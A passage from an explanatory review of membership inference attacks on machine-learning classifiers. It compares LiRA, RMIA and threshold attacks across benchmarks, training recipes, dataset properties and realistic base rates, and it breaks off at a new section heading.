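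Their conclusion that RMIA is far ahead at low false-positive rates also has exceptions. On CIFAR-100, RMIA identified the most members for four of the six architectures, but modified entropy did better for the four-layer network (3.28% against 0.78%) and ResNet-50 (7.97% against 4.32%). On CIFAR-10, RMIA identified no members, and LiRA was the best of the seven attacks, with 1.38%.

Differences of two or three points in this benchmark are not reliable, because the paper's tables give different values for some results that should be identical. One gives LiRA's audit-mode accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 56.19% and another as 59.19%. RMIA scored 56.53%, so LiRA is behind RMIA in one table and ahead in the other. For the target trained with DP-SGD, the standard training method for differential privacy, the two tables differ on all seven attacks by between 0.9 and 3.4 points, although they rank the attacks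 in the same order. In one of them, LiRA also does better on that target in attack mode (54.17%) than in audit mode (50.03%), which should not happen if the audit threshold is the best one available. The discrepancies are too small to account for the large gaps between attacks. On the baseline, for example, LiRA scored 7.8 points below modified entropy, which is more than twice the biggest discrepancy.

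### The number of shadow models

The evidence for LiRA comes from experiments with far more than five shadow models, such as the 256 that Carlini and colleagues used for most datasets. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), RMIA achieves comparable power with substantially fewer shadow models.

Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, tested how the number of shadow models affects LiRA and RMIA. They took image models that another developer had trained on a large public dataset and retrained only the last layer on CIFAR-10 pictures. They gave both attacks the same shadow models, from 4 to 256, and repeated the experiment with different amounts of training data. The table gives the median share of members caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with LiRA first and RMIA second.

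| Pictures per class | 4 shadow models | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5% / 4% | 39% / 3% | 51% / 2% | 59% / 5% |
| 64 | 0% / 6% | 8% / 8% | 14% / 9% | 18% / 7% |
| 256 | 0% / 3% | 2% / 3% | 7% / 3% | 7% / 3% |
| 1,024 | 0% / 2% | 1% / 2% | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% |

RMIA is ahead in three of the four rows with four shadow models, but LiRA is ahead in all four with 64 or more. RMIA's results hardly change as the number of shadow models grows. The first row covers only 160 images, about 80 of them non-members for any one target model, so a 0.1% limit on false positives allows none.

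A rough calculation shows why LiRA needs so many models. Suppose an attacker uses the offline version and wants to flag only one non-member in 1,000. If the OUT models' rescaled confidence on a record follows a normal distribution, the attacker should flag the record when the target's value is more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. The attacker has to estimate the mean and standard deviation from the OUT models. With 128 of them, the rule would wrongly flag about 0.13% of non-members. With five, it would wrongly flag about 2.4%, 24 times the intended rate, because five values often lie close together by chance, which makes an ordinary result look extreme. Raising the threshold enough to bring the false-positive rate back to 0.1% would make the attack miss most members. RMIA only needs an average for each record, which five models can estimate tolerably well.

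The set-up in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues fits this account. The attacker's data did not overlap with the target's, so no shadow model was trained on the suspect records. LiRA therefore had no IN models and had to judge each record from at most five OUT models. This is a fair test of an attacker who can train only a few shadow models, but it doesn't show how well LiRA performs with many.

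Bai and colleagues' result is limited because they retrained only one layer of an existing model, which is very different from training a ResNet-18 from scratch. They also found that RMIA was sensitive to its threshold γ, and only γ = 2 gave steady results across different amounts of data. Zarifzadeh and colleagues, however, had found that the choice of γ mattered little for models trained from scratch. Better tuning of RMIA might narrow LiRA's lead.

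### Metric, threshold source and training recipe

The studies differ in more than the number of shadow models. The choice of metric also changes rankings, which a benchmark can show directly by calculating several metrics from the same scores. In the baseline table, quantile regression is fourth of seven on accuracy and last at a 0.1% false-positive rate, while RMIA is fifth on accuracy and first at that false-positive rate. But the metric can't explain LiRA's poor results in that table, because LiRA did worse than modified entropy on both measures.

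Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of the threshold's source by running every attack in both modes. Without the best threshold, accuracy on the baseline fell by 6.7 points for LiRA and 1.7 for modified entropy. This widened the gap between them, but LiRA was already behind with the best threshold. The threshold's source doesn't affect the figures at a 0.1% false-positive rate, which all come from audit mode.

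The remaining possible explanation is how the developer trained the target. In the Chen and colleagues baseline, the average loss was 0.0054 on training records and 1.68 on test records. With a gap that large, the target's raw confidence reveals a lot about membership, so adjusting for how hard each record is helps less. An adjustment based on only five models may then do more harm than good. But the adjustment was essential on the CIFAR-10 target that Carlini and colleagues trained with precautions against overfitting. Overfitting also helps LiRA, since *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that the attack's success depends strongly on the ratio of test loss to training loss, but it may help simple thresholds more.

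This explanation is mostly inference. No study here varied the training recipe and the number of shadow models together with everything else fixed. Chen and colleagues came closest, comparing a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 with one pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Modified entropy's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 58.2%, and LiRA's from 74.5% to 59.9%, which put LiRA narrowly ahead of modified entropy. RMIA reached 65.9% and quantile regression 72.6%. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning left modified entropy at 51.2%, barely above guessing, and LiRA at 58.1%. So the training recipe can change the ranking even when the number of shadow models is fixed. But fine-tuning from ImageNet changes more than the degree of overfitting, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

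### Rankings that hold up and rankings that don't

Simple thresholds roughly match or beat a trained attack classifier in comparisons by Song and Mittal, He and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues. The classifier did better only on some very overfitted targets, by a fraction of a point. Thresholds also need less computing power.

There is also fairly good evidence that RMIA beats LiRA at low false-positive rates when the attacker has only a handful of shadow models. Bai and colleagues found this on fine-tuned models, and Chen and colleagues found it on networks trained from scratch, except on CIFAR-10. With 64 or more shadow models, LiRA beat RMIA at every amount of data in the table above, but that evidence comes from one kind of target. LiRA was also ahead in most of Bai and colleagues' other experiments, though RMIA did better with only eight pictures per class from CIFAR-100.

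Which attack ranks first depends on the evaluation protocol. Modified entropy has the highest accuracy when the target is badly overfitted and the attacker knows the true labels, but it can fall to near chance on a fine-tuned target. Quantile regression has good accuracy without the true labels, but it identified almost no members at a 0.1% false-positive rate in the baseline of Chen and colleagues. Changing what the attacker knows can also change the winner. Bai and colleagues included the Inverse Hessian Attack, which assumes that the attacker has the target's parameters and every training record except the one in question. With 65,536 images per class from a medical dataset, LiRA and RMIA did no better than guessing, while the Inverse Hessian Attack identified a median of only 4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, four times what guessing would give.

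Benchmarks can also disagree because they test different things. Chen and colleagues studied machine unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove the influence of certain training records from a finished model. They tested whether an attack could tell a model trained on those records from one retrained without them. A version of BlindMI had the highest average accuracy, 91.0%, ahead of modified entropy at 86.4%. The same version reached only 68.4% on the baseline. When the researchers used the attacks to judge which of two unlearning methods came closer to full retraining, the answer varied with the attack.

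A developer who wants to know how much a classifier leaks should run more than one attack and report the number of shadow models with the results. A weak LiRA score from five shadow models is poor evidence that a model is safe. It is still unknown whether LiRA with 64 or 256 shadow models would overtake modified entropy on the heavily overfitted baseline, but rerunning that experiment with more of them would answer the question.

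## Why does the same attack succeed on some datasets and fail on others?

The data can matter as much as the attack. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues changed one part of the set-up at a time. With the same attacker knowledge each time, the modified-entropy threshold attack had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on CIFAR-100, 66.2% on CIFAR-10 and 63.0% on ImageNet100. Attack accuracy rose and fell with the target model's generalisation gap, which is the usual explanation for such differences and the best one to consider first.

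### What the generalisation gap explains

One simple attack flags every correctly classified record as a member of the training set. Its true-positive rate is the model's training accuracy and its false-positive rate is the test accuracy, so the attacker's advantage, the difference between the two rates, equals the generalisation gap. If a model classifies 99% of its training records correctly and 70% of new ones, the advantage is 29 points. Yeom and colleagues made this argument, which holds for any classifier and any data, provided that members and non-members come from the same population and the attacker knows each record's correct label.

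The gap between training and test accuracy sets a minimum for what an attacker can achieve, and using the target's confidence may improve on it. Tests by Shokri and colleagues show the two effects separately, on a shopping model with 66% test accuracy and a hospital model with 55%. When the models returned only their predicted labels, the attack was 66% accurate on the first and 73% on the second. The gap alone would give 67% and 72.5% if the models classified nearly all their training records correctly. When the models returned all their probabilities, the attack's accuracy rose to 92% and 83%. The probabilities added 26 points on the shopping model but only 10 on the hospital model, and the gap can't explain that difference.

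### Where the gap stops explaining

The same researchers trained models on 10,000 shopping records with Google's commercial service and with two configurations of Amazon's. The Google model had the smallest gap, 34 points, but leaked the most, with the attack reaching a median precision of 94% across the 100 classes. The Amazon models had gaps of 47 and 50 points and median precisions of 74% and 84%. The data were the same, so the difference must come from the kind of model each service built, which neither company disclosed.

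The experiments that introduced LiRA show more clearly that a larger gap between training and test accuracy doesn't always make an attack more successful. Three image models all reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 90% for CIFAR-10, 65% for ImageNet and 60% for CIFAR-100, leaving gaps of 10, 35 and 40 points. The AUC followed the gap, as expected. But at low false-positive rates, LiRA did better against the CIFAR-10 model than against the ImageNet model, despite the smaller gap. The ImageNet attack used 64 shadow models instead of 256, which probably matters little, because going beyond 64 brought only small gains on CIFAR-10. The networks also differed, so the data may not be the whole reason.

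Even among models trained on CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 100 times as many members in some models as in others with the same gap between training and test accuracy. Models with larger gaps tended to leak more, but so did models with higher test accuracy.

The gap misses these differences because accuracy depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model would give a picture's correct label 60% confidence without training on the picture, and 99.9% after training on it. The answer is right both times, so the picture adds nothing to the gap, yet LiRA may easily identify it as training data. A strict false-positive limit also makes the attack's result depend on a few unusual records, while the gap is an average over all records.

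### The number of classes

Shokri and colleagues proposed that models with more classes leak more. To test this, they sorted their shopping records into 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 purchase styles, used Google's service to train a model on 10,000 records for each version, and ran the same attack on each model. The table adds a calculated column for the precision of an attacker who flags every correctly classified record.

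| Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Precision from the gap alone | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 53.6% | 55.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 56.1% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 59.1% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 60.3% | 93.5% |

With 20 classes or fewer, the attack was at most three points better than the gap alone. With 50 classes it was 27 points better, and with 100 it was 33, so something besides the gap changed. That may have been the size of each class rather than the number of classes, because the training set stayed at 10,000 records and the average class shrank from 5,000 records to 100.

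Shokri's team gave two reasons why the number of classes might matter. The more plausible one is that a model has to pick up finer details of its training records to tell many similar classes apart. The other is that a model with more classes returns more probabilities, which give the attacker more to work with, but the team's own tests of defences count against this. When a 100-class shopping model returned only its three highest probabilities, the attack's accuracy stayed at 92%, and with only the single highest it was still 89%. Nearly all the useful information was therefore in one number, which a two-class model also returns.

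Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping the pictures the same and changing only the labels. CIFAR-100 has a second, coarser set of labels that merges its 100 classes into 20. With the coarse labels, modified entropy's balanced accuracy fell from 81.97% to 74.67%. The effect was much larger at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where the share of members caught fell from 8.92% to 0.50% for modified entropy and from 9.44% to 2.12% for RMIA. They attribute the drop to the shorter list of probabilities, but the three-probability test makes that explanation doubtful. Merging classes also gives each class five times as many pictures and makes the task easier to learn.

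To separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of the number of examples per class, a study has to hold the examples per class fixed. Shokri and colleagues came close to doing this. Their attack's median precision was 78% on a CIFAR-10 model with 250 training pictures per class and 98% on a CIFAR-100 model with about 200. But the CIFAR-100 models were also far more overfitted (the one with the most training data had a test accuracy of only 20%). Tobaben and colleagues varied the number of classes in fine-tuned models while keeping the examples per class the same. Vulnerability rose with the number of classes, though less consistently than it fell with more examples. So the number of classes probably has some effect of its own, but it can't determine vulnerability by itself, since CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100 both have 100 classes and are at opposite ends of the benchmark results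 above.

### Variation and entropy

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits in which examples of the same digit look much alike. Against a model trained on it, the attack by Shokri and colleagues had a precision of 51.7%, barely better than guessing. An attack that used only the gap between the model's training accuracy (98.4%) and test accuracy (92.8%) would have had a precision of 51.5%. Shokri and colleagues attributed their result to the small number of classes and the lack of variation within each class. Low variation may well have kept the gap small, since a model that has learned from about a thousand sevens has little left to learn from one more, but the result doesn't show that variation had any other effect.

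Shokri's team also compared the entropy of the target model's predictions on members and non-members, and found a visible difference where the attack worked. The attack is therefore easier on datasets where the model's predictions are uncertain for new records but confident for the records it trained on.

The attack depends on the difference in entropy between members and non-members, not on its overall level. The researchers raised the entropy of every answer by dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. Even with a constant of 20, the attack's accuracy fell only from 92% to 84% on the shopping data and from 83% to 76% on the hospital data, because the model's answers for members and non-members still differed.

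### Wrong labels

A network can fit a picture of a dog labelled "truck" only by memorising it, because the label follows no pattern the network could learn from other pictures. To see how this affects privacy, Chen and colleagues replaced 10% of the CIFAR-100 training labels at random and retrained the target model. Modified entropy's balanced accuracy rose from 81.97% to 87.49%, RMIA's from 75.26% to 80.84% and LiRA's from 74.15% to 78.85%. Across error rates from 1% to 50%, models with more wrong labels were more vulnerable.

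The harm extends beyond the mislabelled pictures. Balanced accuracy rose by 5.5 points, so the shares of members and non-members correctly identified rose by 11 points in total. Modified entropy must already have identified at least 64% of members to reach 82% accuracy. Only a tenth of members had wrong labels, so identifying every one of them would add at most about 4 points. The remaining 7 or so must come from correctly labelled records. The likely reason is that wrong labels make the model worse at classifying new pictures, so non-members stand out more.

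The results at strict thresholds are consistent with this. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, label errors barely changed the share of members that modified entropy caught (9.18%, up from 8.92%), and RMIA's share fell from 9.44% to 7.22%. Modified entropy became much better at ruling records out. With a threshold that missed only 0.1% of members, it cleared 72% of non-members, up from 61%. Quantile regression became less accurate, falling from 80.5% to 77.6%. Label errors therefore make the average result worse for privacy without making it much easier to identify a member with near certainty.

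### Examples per class: a power law

Several of these experiments changed the number of training examples per class along with the property of interest. Tobaben and colleagues studied that number directly, both in theory and on fine-tuned image models, and found a simple relationship:

log(TPR − FPR) = −b log(S) − c

Here S is the number of training examples per class, the false-positive rate is fixed in advance, and b and c are constants. This is called a power law because the advantage is proportional to S raised to the power −b.

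The theory starts from a simplified classifier.

1. Each class has a true centre, a point in a space with many dimensions.
2. The records of a class scatter around its centre in a bell-curve pattern.
3. To train the classifier, the developer averages S records from each class, which gives an estimated centre.
4. To score a new record against a class, the classifier multiplies the record's coordinates by those of the estimated centre and adds up the products. A higher score means a better match.

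This is close to fine-tuning only the last layer of an existing network, as Bai and colleagues did. The existing network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the new layer compares that list with one set of weights per class.

The attacker sees the score of a suspect record, x. If x was in the training set, it made up 1/S of its class's average and pulled the estimated centre towards itself, which raised its score by an amount proportional to 1/S. The score also varies from one training set to another because the other records differ, and the standard deviation of an average of S records shrinks only in proportion to 1/√S. LiRA's success depends on that increase divided by the standard deviation, which is proportional to 1/√S. When this ratio is small, the advantage is nearly proportional to it, so b is one half.

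Suppose a developer has 1,000 training examples per class, and an attacker who accepts a 10% false-positive rate catches 12% of members, an advantage of 2 percentage points. With 100,000 examples per class, the signal from any one record is 100 times weaker and the noise is 10 times weaker. The attacker then catches 10.2% of members, so 100 times as much data reduces the advantage only tenfold, to 0.2 points.

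The slope of one half is exact only in the limit of many examples. At stricter false-positive rates, the advantage falls faster when examples are few. In the simplified model, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a tenfold cut in the distance, from 1 standard deviation to 0.1, reduces the advantage more than 40-fold, from 1.7 percentage points to 0.04. The LiRA results of Bai and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with 256 shadow models, show the same pattern. Under the law, the advantage should have halved each time the number of pictures per class quadrupled, from 16 up to 1,024. It fell by factors of about 3.3, 2.6 and 2.4, getting closer to 2 as the classes grew.

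The constant c depends on the false-positive rate and the record. The shift is larger for records far from their class's centre, so unusual records have a higher advantage at every size. The formula also gives a reason to think variation within a class matters. If records scatter equally in every direction, a typical record's advantage grows with the scatter. In a class of near-identical records, each is so close to the centre that leaving it out changes very little.

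### How well the law predicts

To test the law, Tobaben and colleagues took a vision transformer, an image network, already trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and trained a new last layer for each dataset. The datasets included CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, satellite images (EuroSAT), aerial scenes in 45 classes, 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and Patch Camelyon, a two-class set of tissue images. They ran LiRA with 256 shadow models and repeated each experiment six times. The advantage fell along roughly straight lines on a logarithmic plot, consistent with the law. RMIA's results also followed the law, but less steadily.

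They then fitted an equation that predicts the advantage from the number of examples per class and the number of classes. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it accounted for 93% of the variation in the results it was fitted to. It also accounted for 79% of the variation for a network it was not fitted to, a ResNet-50 with a new last layer. Predictions were also good when the developer trained a small set of extra parameters throughout the network along with the new last layer. This is good evidence for the law within its range. But the researchers used only datasets on which test accuracy exceeded 80%, so there is less evidence for the law on hard tasks, where models often have the widest gaps.

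The equation predicted too little leakage for networks trained from scratch, possibly because such networks learn all their parameters from the private data, not just a few. Another possible reason is that the published from-scratch results came from a stronger form of LiRA, which also queries altered copies of each picture. The law also requires the distance between a record's IN and OUT scores, measured in standard deviations, to shrink towards zero as the data grow, and nobody has shown that it does in a large network trained from scratch. In the comparison above, the ImageNet model had roughly 600 training pictures per class against 2,500 for CIFAR-10, so the law would predict more leakage from ImageNet, but LiRA did better on CIFAR-10 at low false-positive rates.

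The law also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the other training records. Randomness in those records creates the noise that hides any one record, so an attacker who already knows them faces much less noise.

### The most exposed records

Because an attack's average success can fall while a few people remain at risk, Tobaben and colleagues trained 257 models on Patch Camelyon data and measured the attack's success on each picture separately. For high quantiles of the pictures, ranked by vulnerability, the fitted slopes were between 0.48 and 0.57, close to the theoretical 0.5. For the most vulnerable picture, the slope was only 0.27. At that rate, 100 times as much data cuts the attack's advantage by a factor of about 3.5, and a tenfold cut takes about 5,000 times as much. The slope steepened to 0.35 once there were at least 32,768 examples per class, so the extreme cases may eventually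 follow the law too.

The researchers calculated how many examples per class it would take for the predicted true-positive rate to fall to the limit that differential privacy sets for a given ε. For ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 10%, that limit is about 27%. The table gives the numbers for a two-class problem.

| ε | Average record, 10% FPR | Average record, 1% FPR | Average record, 0.1% FPR | Most exposed record, 10% FPR |
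|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 160 | 2,700 | 19,000 | 7 million |
| 0.50 | 1,100 | 16,000 | 88,000 | 260 million |
| 0.25 | 5,400 | 69,000 | 320,000 | 5.5 billion |

At a false-positive rate of 10%, 160 examples per class are enough for the average record, but the most exposed record needs 7 million. The larger figures are extrapolations and could be far off. Reaching them also wouldn't provide differential privacy, which limits every attack on every record, because the table covers only one attack at one false-positive rate. A developer with a few thousand records per class can't rely on dataset size to protect the most unusual people in the data.

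### Ordinary tables of personal data

Much sensitive data comes as simple tables with a few possible outcomes, such as whether a patient survived. In *SoK: Challenges in Tabular Membership Inference Attacks*, Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on such data and ran their own tests on nine tables of 318 to 48,446 rows, with 2 to 30 classes. They trained six kinds of model, including logistic regression, random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) and a small neural network.

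Averaged across the six kinds of model, the online version of LiRA had an AUC between 48% and 59%, depending on the table, and identified between 1.2% and 4.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The review concludes that attacks on tabular data are generally only slightly better than guessing, and that overfitting does not reliably predict which models leak. Its main example is a random forest trained on people's location histories, which was badly overfitted yet gave LiRA an AUC of only 50.7%. By contrast, a model of student dropout with an overfitting gap of under 13 points gave an AUC of nearly 60%.

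The random forest's accuracies suggest instead that the model leaked heavily and LiRA missed it. The model classified 97.9% of its training records correctly and 52.6% of its test records, a gap of 45 points. An attacker who flagged every correctly classified record as a training record would therefore have a balanced accuracy of about 73%, which equals the AUC because the attack answers only yes or no. Pêra and colleagues found that simple attacks of this kind did better on overfitted models, and warned that weak attacks can create a false sense of privacy.

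Other results also indicate that the attacks, rather than the data, explain the low averages. A shadow-model classifier had an average AUC of 38.5% on the location data, well below guessing, which suggests that it had learned the wrong rule from its single shadow model. Small tables also make the numbers noisy. The smallest left only about 40 non-members to test, so a false-positive limit of 1% allowed no false alarms. These attacks did score low on average, but that is weak evidence that simple tables are safe.

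The review is more pessimistic about the risk to individuals. It looked at single-outs, people whose combination of ordinary details is unique in the data. In a table of Covid patients, 330 people had a unique combination of age, sex, date of first positive test and days in hospital. Even attacks with low average scores flagged a large share of single-outs, although the share varied a good deal between tables. This fits the theory above, in which records far from the centre of their class are easier to detect.

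However, Pêra and colleagues evaluated single-outs only among members and did not report how often the attacks flagged unique people whom the model had never trained on. Without that figure, an attack with a high share of single-outs caught may have caught them only because it flags many records of every kind. One table had just eight single-outs, and an attack that flagged everybody would have caught all eight.

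## How much of the reported success survives realistic conditions?

The test of single-outs did not account for false alarms, which matter even more in real attacks. In most experiments described so far, half the tested records were members, many target models were badly overfitted, and the attacker sometimes used the correct answers to set the threshold. A real attacker can't rely on these advantages.

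### An early warning, measured with accuracy

Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2023), in *SoK: Membership Inference is Harder Than Previously Thought*, reviewed the literature and found that most attacks had done well only on overfitted models. They then attacked only models that generalised well, including a VGG-11 image network with 100% accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training pictures and 92.4% on test pictures. In the set-up most generous to the attacker, they told it which of several thousand records were members, and it trained a small neural network on the target's highest probabilities for those records. This attack's average accuracy was at most 55.4%, and its best single result was 58%. Changing the target's optimiser or regularisation made little difference.

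Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos measured only accuracy on a test set of half members and half non-members, which can hide a few badly exposed records. They justified this by assuming that a false alarm is as bad for the attacker as a missed member. Their attack also ignored each record's difficulty and correct label. LiRA uses both, and it identified 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% on a CIFAR-10 model with a slightly smaller accuracy gap.

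### LiRA against better-trained targets

That LiRA result comes from the most thorough test of the question, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, by Najeeb Jebreel, Mona Khalil, David Sánchez and Josep Domingo-Ferrer. The team used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and Purchase-100, the shopping records in 100 classes. They gave the attacker 256 shadow models, data from the same source as the target's, and the target's architecture and settings. Only the developer's behaviour changed, between three recipes:

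- The baseline copies the training in the original LiRA experiments. For pictures, it uses flipped, shifted and partly masked copies.
- Anti-overfitting uses a wider range of altered pictures, randomly switches off some of the network's units during training (dropout), and penalises large parameters more heavily (weight decay).
- Transfer learning keeps those precautions but starts from a network already trained on ImageNet, then fine-tunes it briefly on the private data.

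The table gives results for the online version of LiRA, with the threshold still tuned on the target. The loss ratio is the average test loss divided by the average training loss.

| Data and recipe | Loss ratio | Test accuracy | Members caught at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 71.0 | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, anti-overfitting | 1.88 | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, transfer learning | 1.36 | 97.0% | 0.5% |
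| CIFAR-100, baseline | 10.2 | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, anti-overfitting | 1.50 | 68.2% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, transfer learning | 1.84 | 83.6% | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs, baseline | 1.37 | 98.7% | 0.27% |
| Traffic signs, transfer learning | 1.01 | 98.9% | 0.11% |
| Purchase-100, baseline | 1.70 | 94.9% | 4.5% |
| Purchase-100, anti-overfitting | 1.22 | 93.2% | 0.8% |

On CIFAR-10, leakage fell about twentyfold from the first recipe to the last, while test accuracy rose by more than three points. The traffic-sign model leaked almost nothing under either recipe.

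The CIFAR-10 figures slightly overstate the fall because they come from a single version of LiRA, whereas an attacker would use whichever version works best on each model. The version with a single variance for all records did slightly worse on the baseline but better on the other two models, where it identified 3.5% and 0.8% of members.

Techniques that reduce overfitting can also lower accuracy, as they did by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on Purchase-100. The team also tried 22 recipes with a different network on CIFAR-10. Their preferred combination cut the share of members identified from 5.9% to 1.2% and lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 93.2%. Every recipe that leaked less than that was also less accurate. Transfer learning avoids this trade-off, but it requires a large separate dataset that needs no protection.

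The same experiments show again that AUC can mislead. Against the CIFAR-10 baseline, a single loss threshold for all records had a higher AUC than offline LiRA (0.60 versus 0.56). But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the single threshold identified 0.1% of members, no better than guessing, while offline LiRA identified 3.3%.

The team suggests the loss ratio as a warning sign that a developer can compute without running any attack. Across 41 models, the ratio and LiRA's success had a rank correlation of 0.78. But the ratio can't replace an attack, as the table shows. The CIFAR-10 baseline has seven times the loss ratio of the CIFAR-100 baseline but leaks less. The team describes models with ratios below 2 as much less vulnerable, yet LiRA identified 4.5% of the members of the Purchase-100 baseline, which has a ratio of 1.70. A low ratio can also mean that the model has learned little. One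 over-regularised network had a perfect ratio of 1.00 and a test accuracy of 19%.

Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, found an even larger effect. They trained over 1,000 networks of one design on the same CIFAR pictures and attacked them with LiRA. When training included no altered copies of the pictures, the attack caught 19.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When training combined every kind of alteration, it caught 0.18%, and test accuracy rose from 76.6% to 89.2%. Stopping training early also cut leakage, from 18.3% to 0.1%, but accuracy fell from 76.8% to 67.4%. Altered copies are therefore the better option to try first for developers who want both privacy and accuracy.

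The starting point makes the improvement look larger than it would be in practice, since few developers would train an image classifier with no altered copies. The 0.18% may also be too low. When Rahmani and colleagues trained the shadow models with the same mix of alterations as the target, the attack got worse, although matching the target's training more closely normally helps. They attribute this to the randomness of the alterations, but the attack could also have needed further tuning for such targets. Training well also doesn't determine how much a model leaks, because models with the same accuracy gap differed up to tenfold in leakage.

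### From false alarms to precision

Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on the base rate p, the share of members among the people the attacker might test:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Precision is the number of members an attack flags divided by the total number of people it flags. Suppose an attack catches 2% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, and the attacker runs it on 100,000 people.

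| Base rate | Members in the list | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 200 | 90 | 69% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 20 | 99 | 17% |

The attack is the same in every row. At a base rate of 1%, five out of six records it flags as members are actually non-members, because non-members outnumber members 99 to 1.

Rearranging the formula shows that 95% precision requires a true-positive rate 19 × (1 − p) / p times the false-positive rate, where p is the base rate, the share of the list who are members. That factor is 19 at a base rate of 50%, 171 at 10% and 1,881 at 1%. At a 1% base rate, an attack that catches 2% of members would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% to reach 95% precision.

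The base rate depends on whom the attacker tests, so no single rate is correct for a given model. Low base rates best fit an attacker who searches a large population for members, such as one who tests a whole city against a hospital's model. An attacker who tests only a colleague they already suspect was treated there may start at 50%.

### Thresholds that an outsider could actually set

The attacker needs the right threshold to get a false-positive rate of 0.001%, and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* tests whether it can be found using shadow models. The team used each of the 256 models as the target in turn. For each of the other 255, they found the threshold that gave the desired false-positive rate on that model's own data. The attacker then used the median of those thresholds on the target.

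Tuning the threshold on the target model had made the attack look perfect. Each CIFAR-10 target had about 25,000 non-members, so a false-positive limit of 0.001% allowed no false alarms, and precision was therefore 100% at every base rate. The next table shows online LiRA on CIFAR-10 with thresholds from the shadow models.

| Recipe | Intended FPR | Members caught | Precision, p = 50% | p = 10% | p = 1% |
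|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.001% | 4.0% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Anti-overfitting | 0.001% | 0.22% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Transfer learning | 0.001% | 0.08% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| Baseline | 0.1% | 10.2% | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| Anti-overfitting | 0.1% | 2.8% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Transfer learning | 0.1% | 0.56% | 83.8% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

At the stricter setting, LiRA is still reliable against the overfitted baseline but not against the better-trained models, where results vary widely between targets. For the anti-overfitting recipe at a base rate of 1%, its precision is 66.5%, with a standard deviation of 35 points.

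Part of that spread comes from the small size of the test. For a typical target model trained with anti-overfitting measures, the attack identified about 50 of 25,000 members. Precision is 100% with no false alarms, but a single false alarm lowers it to 85% at a base rate of 10% and to 34% at a base rate of 1%. A test with 25,000 non-members can't measure a false-positive rate of 0.001%, so the 0.1% rows, where about 25 false alarms are expected, are better evidence of how precision falls.

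A few bad failures can also make an attack less reliable than its average precision suggests. For the anti-overfitting recipe, the average false-positive rate was 0.033% instead of 0.001%, with a standard deviation of 0.466%. This could happen if the threshold worked on all but one of the 256 targets and wrongly flagged around 7% of that target's non-members. At a base rate of 10%, only about 43% of the flags pooled across all targets would be correct, although the average precision per target is 91%. The attacker can't tell whether their own target is the exception.

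The version of LiRA that uses one variance for all records mostly avoided this failure. On the anti-overfitting models it identified 0.64% of members, nearly three times as many, with a precision of 96.7% at a base rate of 10% and 80.1% at 1%. On the transfer-learning models its precision at the same base rates was 83.5% and 59.3%. Much of the lost reliability therefore comes from the choice of attack, and a careful attacker can recover it.

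The team's claim that shadow models are an outsider's only realistic source of thresholds seems too strong. A false-positive rate depends only on non-members, and an attacker can often find records the developer couldn't have used, such as ones created after the model's release. If the attacker runs the attack on 10,000 such records and sets the threshold so that about ten exceed it, the false-positive rate on the actual target would be near 0.1%, provided the records resemble the ones under suspicion. A rate of 0.001% would require at least several hundred thousand such records.

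*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that wraps around an existing attack and aims to hold its false discovery rate below a chosen limit. This rate is the expected share of wrong flags among all flags, or one minus precision.

1. The attacker trains surrogate models, which play the part of shadow models, and builds a score for how much a record looks like a non-member.
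2. The attacker sets aside a calibration group of non-members and computes their scores.
3. For each suspect record, the attacker finds the share of the calibration group that looks at most as non-member-like as the suspect does. A tiny share suggests membership.
4. The attacker adjusts these shares for the number of records tested and for the fact that they all depend on the same calibration group, then flags the records that fall below the limit.

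This controls the quantity that matters to the attacker. But the guarantee requires extra data from the same distribution as the private training set, and the calibration scores come from the surrogates' outputs. If the target model behaves differently on non-members than the surrogates do, the guarantee can fail for the same reason LiRA's thresholds did.

### Does LiRA flag the same records twice?

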